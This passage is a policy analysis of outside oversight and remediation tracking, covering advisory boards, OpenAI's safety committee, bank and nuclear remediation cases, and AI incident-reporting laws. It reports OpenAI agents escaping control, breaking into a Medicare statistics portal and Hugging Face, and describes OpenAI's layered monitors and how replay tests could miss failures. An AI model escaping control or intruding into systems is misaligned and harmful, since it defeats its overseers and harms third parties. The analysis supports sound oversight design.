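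Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. The company announced eight members on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. One member soon withdrew, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met. It is reasonable for a developer to want members with conflicting political views, but it should publish its selection criteria and consult staff before it announces names. A fixed term would also have made the council harder to cancel over a week of bad publicity.

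Meta gave its Oversight Board much better protection. In 2019 it committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust that pays the board's members and staff. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are only advice, but Meta must answer them publicly. By the board's own count, Meta has carried out or made progress on about three quarters of its more than 300 recommendations.

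The board's remit is narrow, however. It can review posts and the rules that apply to them, but has no right to inspect the ranking system that determines how many people see a post. It also cannot review private messages or Meta's decisions to comply with local law. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for announcing these changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. It could rule on posts under the new rules, but had no power over how Meta had made the decision. A similar board at OpenAI could review what ChatGPT told a user, but not who allowed a training run to continue.

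### OpenAI's committee of directors

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee differs from an outside advisory board because its members are directors. They can make the company act, but they share responsibility for the result. Unlike outside advisers, they would therefore be criticising themselves if they reported that the company had failed.

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, soon after several senior safety staff had left. At first it could only make recommendations, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was meant to examine, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. That September OpenAI reorganised it without Altman. The Decoder lists the new members as Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who became chair, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The committee could now delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns, according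 to the Dutch technology site Tweakers. The 2025 memorandum with California secured the committee's place in the non-profit and its power to require safeguards.

Kolter interprets this role broadly, telling an interviewer that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons to mental health (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as safety and security. Not For Private Gain has asked for both, and for the non-profit board's resolution defining the committee's authority.

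Of the committee's members, only Kolter and Paul Christiano sit solely on the Foundation's board, so if the other three members from 2024 still serve, most of the committee helps run the company whose releases it may have to delay. *OpenAI Report Card* also notes that D'Angelo held a personal stake in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. A chip supplier generally benefits when its customer trains more models, though this does not show that D'Angelo has ever put profit before safety. The committee could address concerns about conflicts of interest by publishing when its members withdraw from a decision.

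Christiano joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he now stays out of all model evaluations there and anything that concerns OpenAI. His appointment gave the committee an expert, but it also means he no longer helps the government test any developer's models.

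The best evidence that the committee has influence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, its requests for more information had caused other delays, and management had not resisted. This is more than most advisory boards can show, though Kolter gave few details about the reasons for the delays.

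Much less is known about the committee's role in the Hugging Face affair, beyond OpenAI's statement that it is overseeing the investigation. There is no public sign that it has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the non-profit a grant-making organisation, which is an odd description given that the non-profit's committee can halt a release.

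Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, appealed to this committee, among others, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise of employee-like access for assessors. Nothing OpenAI has published obliges the committee to reply to such a letter.

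OpenAI could add an outside advisory board without weakening the committee. The advisers would examine how warnings move through the company and publish their advice, and the committee would have to respond publicly within 60 days. The committee could use its authority to make the company act on the advice it accepted, and if it rejected any, the public would see which directors had refused and why.

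### Do these boards only lend respectability?

Critics often suspect that a company sets up a board to borrow its members' reputations. When OpenAI formed a commission in April 2025 to advise its non-profit on philanthropy, Fortune (2025) suggested that the real aim might be to win support for freeing the business from the non-profit's control. That October, OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose role is to advise and ask questions. Neither body was meant to stop anything, and OpenAI could benefit from the members' reputations whatever they advised.

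Members can limit this by stating publicly what their presence does not mean. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He doubted that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and his own committee should be judged the same way.

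Some of these boards have influenced company decisions. The Baker Panel got BP to accept years of outside checks, and Kolter's committee has delayed models. But a board can change many small decisions and still have no influence on the large ones, as happened with Meta's board in January 2025. The share of recommendations that a company accepts is therefore a poor measure of a board's influence, and a board can also raise that share by recommending what managers already planned to do.

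By contrast, counting public disputes would understate a board's influence. Managers who respect the board may drop a bad plan before a meeting because they know the members will object, and the count would miss this.

A more convincing record would show what the company intended to do before it heard the advice. For important decisions, managers would write down what they planned to do and when, and the board's staff would keep a copy. The board would give its advice in writing, and the company would record its decision and its reasons. A year later, someone outside the company would check whether any change had lasted. It would be hard to argue that the board only made the company look respectable if this record showed several decisions that changed after the board's advice and cost the company money or delayed its work, especially if managers had first argued against the changes.

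OpenAI could start with the two delays that Kolter described. For each one it could publish the model's name, the planned and actual release dates, what the committee asked for and what the company changed. If the models have since been released, little of this should still need to be secret. OpenAI could publish a similar record for the restart of 7 July, even if the record showed only that nobody had asked the committee.

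## Requiring progress reports and deciding when a fix is finished

Auditors usually come once a year and advisers meet every few months. In between, anyone following a company's fixes depends mostly on the company's own account of them. The company can mislead readers without lying. For example, it may call a change complete because someone has written a policy, and readers will assume that staff now follow it.

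### What a usable report contains

A progress report is easiest to check if it covers the same list of changes every time. Otherwise, a company could raise its completion rate by merging two difficult items or dropping one, without fixing anything. Each change needs one named owner, because it is hard to question a committee about a missed deadline. If a deadline changes, the report should show both the original and the new date. The company should also attach evidence for each change, such as the log of a drill rather than a slide describing it.

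The report has to go to someone who can ask questions, demand the underlying records and refuse to accept an item. A public version also helps, because employees and outside victims may know an entry is wrong when the official recipient doesn't.

The word "complete" causes the most trouble, and three separate stages work better. A change is *designed* when the company has decided what it will do and someone with authority has approved it. It is *in place* when staff have the new rule, tool or training and are using it. It is *shown to work* when several months of real events, or realistic drills if real events are rare, confirm that it solves the problem.

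A rule that lets on-call staff halt a training run has been designed once an executive signs it. It is in place once every responder knows the rule and has the software permissions to use it. It is shown to work once responders have halted runs after both real alerts and unannounced drills, including some at night. An outside overseer should not mark the fix as finished until then.

### A ledger of thirty changes

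Suppose a company owes a regulator 30 changes and reports that 27 are complete. A reviewer then examines the evidence for each:

| | Changes | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Company calls complete | 27 | 90% |
| Reviewer finds in place | 21 | 70% |
| Reviewer finds shown to work | 12 | 40% |

The closure rate is therefore 40 per cent, not 90. Six of the company's 27 changes have been written down but not put into practice, so the company has more work to do on them. Another nine are in place but too new or too little used to judge, and may need only time. A regulator who saw only the 90 per cent figure could not tell these two groups apart.

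Four invented entries show how the ledger would record this:

| Change | Owner and due date | Latest evidence | Company's status | Reviewer's status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call staff can halt any run | Head of incident response, 31 March | Staff halted the run in time in all nine alerts and drills over six months | Complete | Shown to work |
| An executive approves each restart in writing | Chief operating officer, 31 March | Approvals for all 11 restarts, none of them at a weekend | Complete | In place |
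| Messages between isolated agents raise an alert | Head of security, 30 June | An approved specification, but nobody has switched the alert on | Complete | Designed |
| Directors receive every severe alert each month | Company secretary, 30 September | A draft template | Under way | Not yet designed |

A percentage also counts every change equally. The 12 closed items might all be easy ones, so the reviewer should pick out the few changes that would have prevented the original failure and report on those separately. The total also has to stay at 30. Otherwise, once the company had finished 27 items, it could drop the other three and claim to have finished them all.

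### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, spent more than four years under a similar arrangement. It had charged customers for financial advice they never got, used an outdated definition of a heart attack to refuse insurance claims, and broken anti-money-laundering rules. In 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, set up a three-person panel to find out why.

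The *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) found weaknesses in governance, culture and accountability, and made 35 recommendations. It concluded that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". According to APRA's (2018) summary, the bank's system for managing operational risk "worked better on paper than in practice", so a plan that only produced new paperwork would have repeated that fault.

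#### The promise and the plan

Commonwealth Bank gave APRA a formal promise under section 18A of Australia's Banking Act (APRA, *Enforceable Undertaking*, 2018). The bank had 60 days to agree a plan with measurable responses, dates and responsible executives. An independent reviewer approved by APRA would report every three months (Commonwealth Bank, 2018).

APRA also raised the bank's minimum capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses, by A$1 billion. Unlike with a fine, the bank kept the money, but it could no longer pay it out or use it to support more lending. APRA said it would keep the requirement in place until it was satisfied that the bank had addressed the recommendations.

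Promontory's *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's Remedial Action Plan* (2018) reports that the bank described a "target state" for each recommendation, meaning how it would operate once it had fixed the problem. The bank then divided the work into milestones to design, implement and embed the change, each with a due date and written criteria for closing it. A senior executive was accountable for each recommendation, and part of that executive's pay depended on the result.

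When the bank thought it had finished a milestone, it sent the reviewer a "closure pack" of evidence. In its tables, the reviewer separated "completed by CBA" from "assessed by Promontory as effective". Commonwealth Bank (2019) reported that it had submitted 24 of 154 milestones by 30 November 2018. The reviewer had accepted 18 and was still assessing six.

The reviewer was Promontory, the consulting firm that New York's regulator had criticised three years earlier for its work for Standard Chartered. Commonwealth Bank hired Promontory with APRA's approval and could comment on its drafts only to correct facts. Promontory had commented on the draft plan, including the closure criteria, before APRA endorsed the plan. This probably improved the plan, but Promontory then spent three years applying criteria it had helped to set.

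#### How the reviewer closed items

Promontory's *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's Remedial Action Plan* (2021), the last of 13 reports, describes the work in unusual detail. Closure packs ran from a dozen pages to more than a thousand. For most design milestones, the reviewers asked for more information or action before accepting the bank's claim. They took an average of 14 weeks to pass a milestone and 20 weeks to close a recommendation, and the slowest milestone took nearly 54 weeks. Anyone planning such a review should allow for this, because a company that submits everything in the last month will wait months for an answer.

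For some of the embedding milestones, the reviewers tested samples and had staff walk them through the procedures. These checks showed that the bank's risk software held poor data. To close a whole recommendation, the bank also had to show that the improvement had lasted since it finished the final milestone.

This extra requirement made a large difference to the figures. By the end of September 2020 the bank had submitted 157 of the plan's eventual 177 milestones (89 per cent), but only 21 of its 45 recommendations for closure (47 per cent). The plan had more recommendations than the inquiry because the bank split some of them up. An outsider who heard only the milestone figure would have thought the bank was nearly finished.

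#### Releasing the capital

| Date | What happened | Extra capital required |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | APRA published the inquiry and accepted the undertaking | A$1 billion |
| November 2020 | APRA's own checks supported the reviewer's finding of significant progress | A$500 million |
| September 2021 | The reviewer closed the last recommendations | A$500 million |
| September 2022 | APRA finished checking whether the changes had lasted | None |

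APRA's approach in the year after September 2021 is the part of this case most worth copying. Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced that the reviewer had closed every item, but the undertaking and half the extra capital stayed in place while the bank showed that its changes would last. APRA (2020) had announced this condition in advance, so the bank could not complain that the regulator had changed its requirements. APRA (2022) lifted the remaining requirements only after further checks of its own.

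The extra year was also necessary because some work remained unfinished even though all the recommendations were closed. Promontory had closed some before the supporting evidence could exist, for instance when it would come from a yearly pay round that had not happened yet. During the pandemic, the bank had also moved some of its new minimum standards out of the plan and into ordinary business. Promontory still described this unfinished work as material, and wrote that some outcomes had "just passed".

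It is hard to know how much the bank changed. Commonwealth Bank (2022) quoted Promontory's view that the shift in the bank's thinking about customers was "little short of transformative", but the bank had hired Promontory. APRA's checks are better evidence, although APRA did not describe in its announcement what it tested. The bank paid A$3.55 million in 2023 and A$7.5 million in 2024 over marketing messages that broke spam rules. These breaches were much less serious than the earlier ones, but the second penalty suggests that the bank still sometimes failed to fix a problem after a regulator had pointed it out.

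APRA used the same approach with a rival bank, Westpac. APRA reports that it imposed A$1 billion in extra capital requirements in two equal parts during 2019 and removed the first A$500 million in July 2024. It kept the rest in place until Westpac had finished its remaining work and APRA had checked whether the improvements would last.

### Tracking recommendations in public

APRA designed its arrangement for one bank, whereas GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, tracks thousands of recommendations to federal agencies. It lists each one in a public database and checks its status at least once a year. GAO staff mark a recommendation "closed, implemented" only after they find evidence that the agency has acted; agreeing to act is not enough. They can also mark it "closed, not implemented" if the agency refuses or events have made the advice pointless. This second label keeps abandoned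 recommendations out of the count of completed ones.

GAO measures its success by the share of its recommendations that agencies have carried out after four years, because in its experience they rarely carry out a recommendation left undone for that long. In recent years the share has been between about 70 and 77 per cent, below GAO's target of 80 per cent. This is respectable for an office that cannot order agencies to act, but it means that roughly a quarter of its recommendations are never carried out or take longer than four years.

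The rate mostly measures whether agencies acted, not whether the problem went away. GAO applies a stricter test before it takes anything off its High-Risk List, which covers government programmes especially prone to waste or failure. The agency must have committed leaders, enough people and money, a plan and a way to monitor it, and it must also demonstrate progress on the problem itself. For an AI developer, the GAO database would be a good model for the ledger, but the High-Risk List would be a better model for deciding when a fix is finished.

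### How much to publish

Commonwealth Bank published all 13 of its reviewer's reports. HSBC, prosecutors and several regulators fought for years to keep one monitor's report secret.

In 2012 HSBC admitted that weak controls had let drug traffickers launder money through the bank. It agreed to pay $1.9 billion and accept a monitor for five years, and American prosecutors postponed the criminal case. In January 2015 the monitor, Michael Cherkasky, delivered a report of about 1,000 pages. In a short summary for the court, the government wrote that HSBC had made progress, but too slowly. An HSBC mortgage customer then asked the judge to release the full report.

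The judge ordered the report published with redactions in 2016. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed, arguing that criminals could learn where the bank's controls were weak, that employees would stop speaking frankly, and that foreign regulators would be less willing to let monitors work in their countries. In 2017 an appeal court ruled for them on the narrower ground that the judge had no general power to supervise the agreement, so the report was not a court document that the public had a right to see. Prosecutors dropped the charges that December, when the five-year agreement ended. BuzzFeed News journalists sued for the report under freedom of information law, and in 2024 another appeal court sent their case back to the lower court to examine more closely what harm disclosure would do.

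The risk of helping criminals is a good reason to withhold some pages of such a report, since a money launderer could use a list of transactions that the bank fails to screen, but it is a weak reason to hide how many required changes were late. The public also had a strong interest in that figure, because prosecutors were deciding whether HSBC had done enough to avoid trial. With the whole report kept secret, the public got only a few sentences from the prosecutors who had made the deal.

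A ledger makes it easier to separate public material from confidential material. A developer could publish each change, its owner's job title, the dates and the reviewer's verdict every quarter, and give the regulator the evidence in confidence. Until it has fixed an open security flaw, the developer could disclose publicly only that a serious item is overdue.

### Incident notices are a different duty

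AI laws contain many reporting duties, but few require progress reports. A company files an incident notice to tell someone quickly that something has gone wrong, even if the facts are incomplete. It files progress reports over the following months to describe the repairs, and in these, incomplete facts are a reason to leave an item open. If a law combines the two duties, the notice will probably arrive late, because the company will wait until it can also describe the fix.

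| Law | Deadline for a notice | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
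| European Union, AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's and the EU's duties already apply, and the laws in New York and Illinois start to take effect in January 2027.

The differences between the deadlines matter less than they seem to, because the harder question is what counts as an incident. According to Hunton's summary, the Illinois definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. California's definition is similar. If an agent broke into a government website and read some files, that could easily fall outside both definitions.

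The reporting period also begins only when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough about it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a day after its responders worked out what had happened, which would meet any deadline in the table. Most of the delay came earlier, before the warnings reached the right people. Illinois's wording about a reasonable belief could start the period sooner if courts treat an on-call engineer's knowledge as the company's.

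Some of these rules also require later reports. Every three months, large developers in Illinois must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and California has a similar duty. These summaries describe risks and need not list repairs. The EU code comes closer to progress reporting on repairs, since it asks for an update at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. None of the four notices in the table has to go to the organisation that the AI system harmed.

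### The Medicare portal

Australia found out in September how much this gap matters. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, reconstructed what followed from nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages.

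OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing old runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after learning of the break-in and 83 days after it happened. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

Australia caused some of the later delay. OpenAI had emailed a public address for reporting security flaws, and staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Developers should therefore know in advance whom to call, and governments should give them a contact who will understand what is being reported.

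At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company should have told those affected much sooner. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thought it better to warn people with partial information, Information Age reported. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. A two-line warning on 12 August would have let the agency close the security hole four weeks earlier, though OpenAI is right that a vague warning can waste a victim's time.

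OpenAI has since adopted rules for disclosing incidents to the public. As a ministerial staffer summarised them from press reports on 18 September, the company would have six business days to disclose incidents that were ready and 12 to disclose those needing a minor investigation. By that summary, OpenAI decides which group an incident belongs to, and there is no deadline for incidents that need a major investigation. The rules also concern disclosure to the public, although the victim usually needs to know first.

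The victim may not want the public to know. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the portal without mutual agreement. A short silence is sensible while attackers could still use the flaw, but an agency and a company that are both embarrassed could agree to stay silent for a very long time. A better rule would require the developer to tell the victim what it knows within 72 hours of identifying the victim, and to tell the public by a fixed date. The two could agree to postpone that date only while the flaw is open.

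OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents.

### What OpenAI promised Canada

OpenAI owes Canada something closer to a progress report. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 over worrying conversations but had not told the police, and she got around the ban with a second account.

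After meeting Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 4 March, Sam Altman agreed to several actions, listed in Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). The list named no deadlines and no tests of completion, but it is not hard to supply the tests:

| What OpenAI promised | In place when | Shown to work when |
|---|---|---|
| A report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users | The minister has the report | Outsiders have tried the systems on cases that OpenAI did not choose |
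| A direct contact with the national police, the RCMP | Each side knows whom to call | Police confirm that urgent referrals reached an officer in time |
| Directing people in distress to local services | ChatGPT does this across Canada | Test conversations in several provinces lead to services that answer |
| Applying its new standards to cases it had already flagged | OpenAI has reviewed all of them | A second reviewer checks a sample and finds few missed referrals |
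| Assessing how Canadian experts could help review high-risk cases | OpenAI has announced its decision | Experts have taken part in real cases and changed some outcomes |

Five weeks later Solomon announced that Canada's AI Safety Institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on its own report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). This gave the government an outside review, which many voluntary promises never get. The protocols are evidence that OpenAI has designed a change, but to learn whether the change works, the institute would need referral records and the results of the review of old cases.

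That review could be the most informative item on the list. If OpenAI found 50 old cases that it should have referred to the police, Canadians would learn how badly the previous rule had worked. They would want someone else to check a count of zero, because the company has an interest in a low number.

### The claim about earlier alerts

OpenAI told Canada that under its new rules it would have reported Van Rootselaar's conversations to the police. It had made a similar claim about the Hugging Face breach, and in October it added detail. When it replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the replay triggered an alert to the security team at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. According to Business Today, that was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

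The system has several layers. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI says it now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations this way, as well as its employees' use of its coding agent, Codex.

The replay result is plausible and encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the next incident. The engineers built the monitor knowing what the last incident looked like, so it would be surprising if the monitor missed it in a replay. The replay also does not measure false alarms. Suppose one of 10,000 agents escapes, and the monitor catches it but also flags 1 per cent of the others. Responders would get about 100 false alarms along with the real one, and might well treat the real one as they treated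 the alert of 27 June.

An outside reviewer could test the claim in five steps:

1. Fix the version of the system and its alert settings before the test, and record whether engineers had used the July data to tune them.
2. Replay incidents that the engineers had not studied, such as some of the more than 80 losses of control that California says OpenAI has admitted.
3. Run the system on several weeks of ordinary activity and count the false alarms.
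4. Take the full list of training runs and evaluations from the software that schedules them, and check that the monitor covered each one.
5. Stage escapes without warning the people on call, and time how long they take to stop the run.

The incident of 20 September tested the last step, which a replay can't test because nobody has to make a decision. OpenAI says its system flagged that escape within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. California alleges that the run went on for two more hours. These accounts could both be true, since a person can open an alert quickly and still take a long time to act on it. If the alert was severe enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule, someone should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the escape.

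On this evidence, a reviewer could mark the monitoring as in place but should list the rule for pausing a run as unfinished. The scope of METR's second assessment at OpenAI is still undecided, and it could include the September logs and a few unannounced drills.

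## Acting on findings and ending the oversight

If an outside reviewer reports that OpenAI's rule for pausing a run still doesn't work, the report alone will not make OpenAI fix it. Someone at the company must have a duty to respond, and there must be consequences if the response is inadequate or never comes.

### A ladder of consequences

Whoever holds power over the organisation can arrange the possible consequences from mild to severe and go only as far as necessary:

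1. A named executive answers each finding in writing by a fixed date, either accepting it or giving reasons for rejecting it.
2. If the overseer finds the answer inadequate, it publishes the disagreement with both sides' reasons.
3. Directors or senior executives personally certify that a fix is complete, and risk penalties if they knowingly sign something false.
4. The organisation pays a fine, preferably one that grows with each week of delay.
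5. A regulator or court limits the activity that caused the failure, for example by forbidding the organisation to expand it.
6. The organisation has to suspend the activity, or loses its licence.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained the reasoning behind such ladders in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator should start with persuasion, which takes few resources and is often sufficient, but managers take persuasion more seriously when they know the regulator can go further. The middle steps matter because managers can guess that a regulator won't shut them down over a late report. Factory owners in Gujarat seem to have made a similar guess about plants only slightly over the pollution limit.

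Developers should be penalized for failing to respond to a problem or fix it, not for reporting it honestly. If OpenAI were fined every time its staff logged an escaped agent, the staff would have a reason to log fewer escapes.

### Millstone and permission to restart

In 1996 all three reactors at the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut were idle. Since 1991, internal reviews by the operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, had found that managers resolved problems poorly and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. The company did not act on the reviews' recommendations in a coordinated way, so another internal review in January 1996 found many of the same problems. Employees were taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

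That August the NRC (1996) ordered an independent assessment of the company's technical repairs. In October the NRC issued a second order, about how managers treated staff who spoke up. The *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (NRC, 1996) barred any reactor from restarting until the company had begun carrying out a plan for handling safety concerns and had an NRC-approved outside overseer. The overseer's staff had free access to the site but could not check activities they had worked on. They reported at least quarterly to the company and the NRC at the same time, and the company had to respond to each recommendation.

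The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved the firm. According to the NRC, the three parties held about a dozen meetings near the plant, open to the public, starting in May 1997.

The NRC authorised one reactor, Unit 3, to restart in June 1998, but it kept the overseer, Little Harbor, in place. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) reports that NRC staff made checking visits about every three weeks over the next seven months. In August they listed eight matters to watch, including a planned reorganisation and who would do the checking after Little Harbor left. They returned in October and found adequate progress overall. By then Little Harbor was only advising, so the NRC could see how managers dealt with complaints with little help.

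Employees were also taking fewer allegations to the NRC. Complaints can fall because people are afraid to make them, but the NRC also had surveys and interviews in which the overwhelming majority of employees said they were willing to raise concerns.

The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that the commissioners agreed in March 1999 to close the order, with the chairman, Shirley Jackson, partly dissenting. The NRC's staff had acknowledged "some fragility" in the new programmes and thought the company's planned outside audits would help. Jackson wanted to make those audits a legal requirement until the reorganisation was complete and the NRC had decided whether Unit 2 could restart. Her colleagues accepted the company's promise along with further NRC inspections. Jackson had the better argument, because if future audits are part of the reason for ending the oversight, the company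 should not be free to cancel them.

### Wells Fargo and the cap on growth

Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017. The bank also had to improve its governance and risk management and replace three directors, according to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). It could keep serving customers, but if one part of its balance sheet grew, another had to shrink.

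The cap cost Wells Fargo's shareholders more each year the bank took to finish its reforms, whereas a fine would have cost them only once. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, the assets of its rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo's stayed just under $2 trillion. The Federal Reserve could also adjust the cap, and in April 2020 it did so to let the bank make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

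The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after an outside review of the bank's improvements and its own assessment, but left the rest of the order in place (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the order in March 2026, after the bank had shown that the improvements made its programme effective and had completed two outside reviews (Federal Reserve, 2026). The bank therefore got its largest reward before the last check, but the rest of the order still gave it a reason to finish the work.

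Michael Barr, formerly the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, credited Wells Fargo's improvement to focused managers, strong board oversight and strict supervision, and said all three would need to continue, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). He was partly judging his own work. The bank had also changed its chief executive and paid large fines, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the cap on its growth.

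The cap didn't produce quick repairs. The bank's managers at first hoped to be free of it by early 2019. In December 2022 another regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled loans and accounts, though some of that conduct predated the cap. A limit on growth gives managers a strong reason to finish the repairs, but they still have to work out how to make them.

### Boeing and the threat of prosecution

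In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. The prosecutors postponed the case for three years and did not require a monitor because, according to JD Supra, they believed the misconduct was neither pervasive nor the work of many employees. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Columbia Law Professor John Coffee Says Boeing Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Coffee objected that prosecutors could not know this because no independent law firm had investigated. Instead of having a monitor, Boeing sent the prosecutors yearly reports on its own progress and met with them every quarter, according to Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*.

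On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three years ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement. An attachment to the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives the reasons. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing identified out-of-order assembly work in several safety assessments as a risk that could lead it to deliver unairworthy aircraft. According to the department, executives cared more about moving aircraft through the factory than about reducing this risk, and Boeing's compliance staff took no part in the assessments.

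Boeing disputed the breach. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business group, argues that the accident seemed to motivate prosecutors as much as any material breach did. The accident may explain the timing, but the assessments predated it. Prosecutors had received reports and held meetings for three years, yet they declared a breach only after an aircraft lost part of its side. A monitor might have read the assessments sooner, although one assigned to prevent fraud might not have inspected the factory.

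In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept three years of probation with an independent monitor. That December, Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor, according to The Texas Lawbook. He also objected that diversity policies might make race a factor in the choice, as Richer reported for the Associated Press. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors gave up the guilty plea and the monitor.

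Boeing instead had to propose an "independent compliance consultant" for the Justice Department to approve. The consultant helps Boeing assess its anti-fraud programme, watches Boeing's own tests and writes at least two reports, which normally stay secret. The consultant may not review the substance of design or manufacturing decisions. Boeing decides which recommendations to follow but must tell the department why it rejects any of them.

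The agreement does contain some of the stronger steps. When it ends, Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify that the programme meets the requirements, and a knowingly false statement to the federal government is a crime. The department can extend the two-year term by up to a year or prosecute Boeing for a breach. But the department has threatened prosecution before, found a breach and settled without a conviction, so Boeing has less reason to believe the threat now.

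Judge O'Connor dismissed the conspiracy charge against Boeing in November 2025, although he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", according to Fortune (2025). He concluded that he could not deny the government's motion merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest, according to *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a Volokh Conspiracy post by the victims' families' lawyer. An appeal court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

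The FAA could influence Boeing more directly. After the 2024 accident it limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. The limit probably affected the factory more than a fraud consultant could.

| | Millstone | Wells Fargo | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lever** | Permission to restart the reactors | A cap on total assets | The threat of prosecution |
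| **Who held it** | The NRC | The Federal Reserve | The Justice Department |
| **Outsider** | An overseer that the NRC approved | Outside reviewers | None under the 2021 agreement; then a consultant whom Boeing proposes |
| **How long** | October 1996 to March 1999 | Cap: February 2018 to June 2025; whole order: until March 2026 | Self-reporting for three years from January 2021; consultant for two years under the 2025 agreement |
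| **What ended it** | Seven months of good performance after the restart | The required reviews and the Federal Reserve's own assessment | The 2021 term ran out, and prosecutors then found a breach; the 2025 agreement ends on a date unless prosecutors change it |

At Millstone and Wells Fargo, the restriction stayed until the organisation could show that it had changed. Under Boeing's 2021 agreement, the charge would have been dropped unless prosecutors declared a breach. Officials who are busy or under political pressure can easily do nothing, so an order should keep the restriction in place if they don't act. Three cases can't prove that this default explains the different outcomes, especially since reactors and banks need a licence anyway, but it is easy to write into an order.

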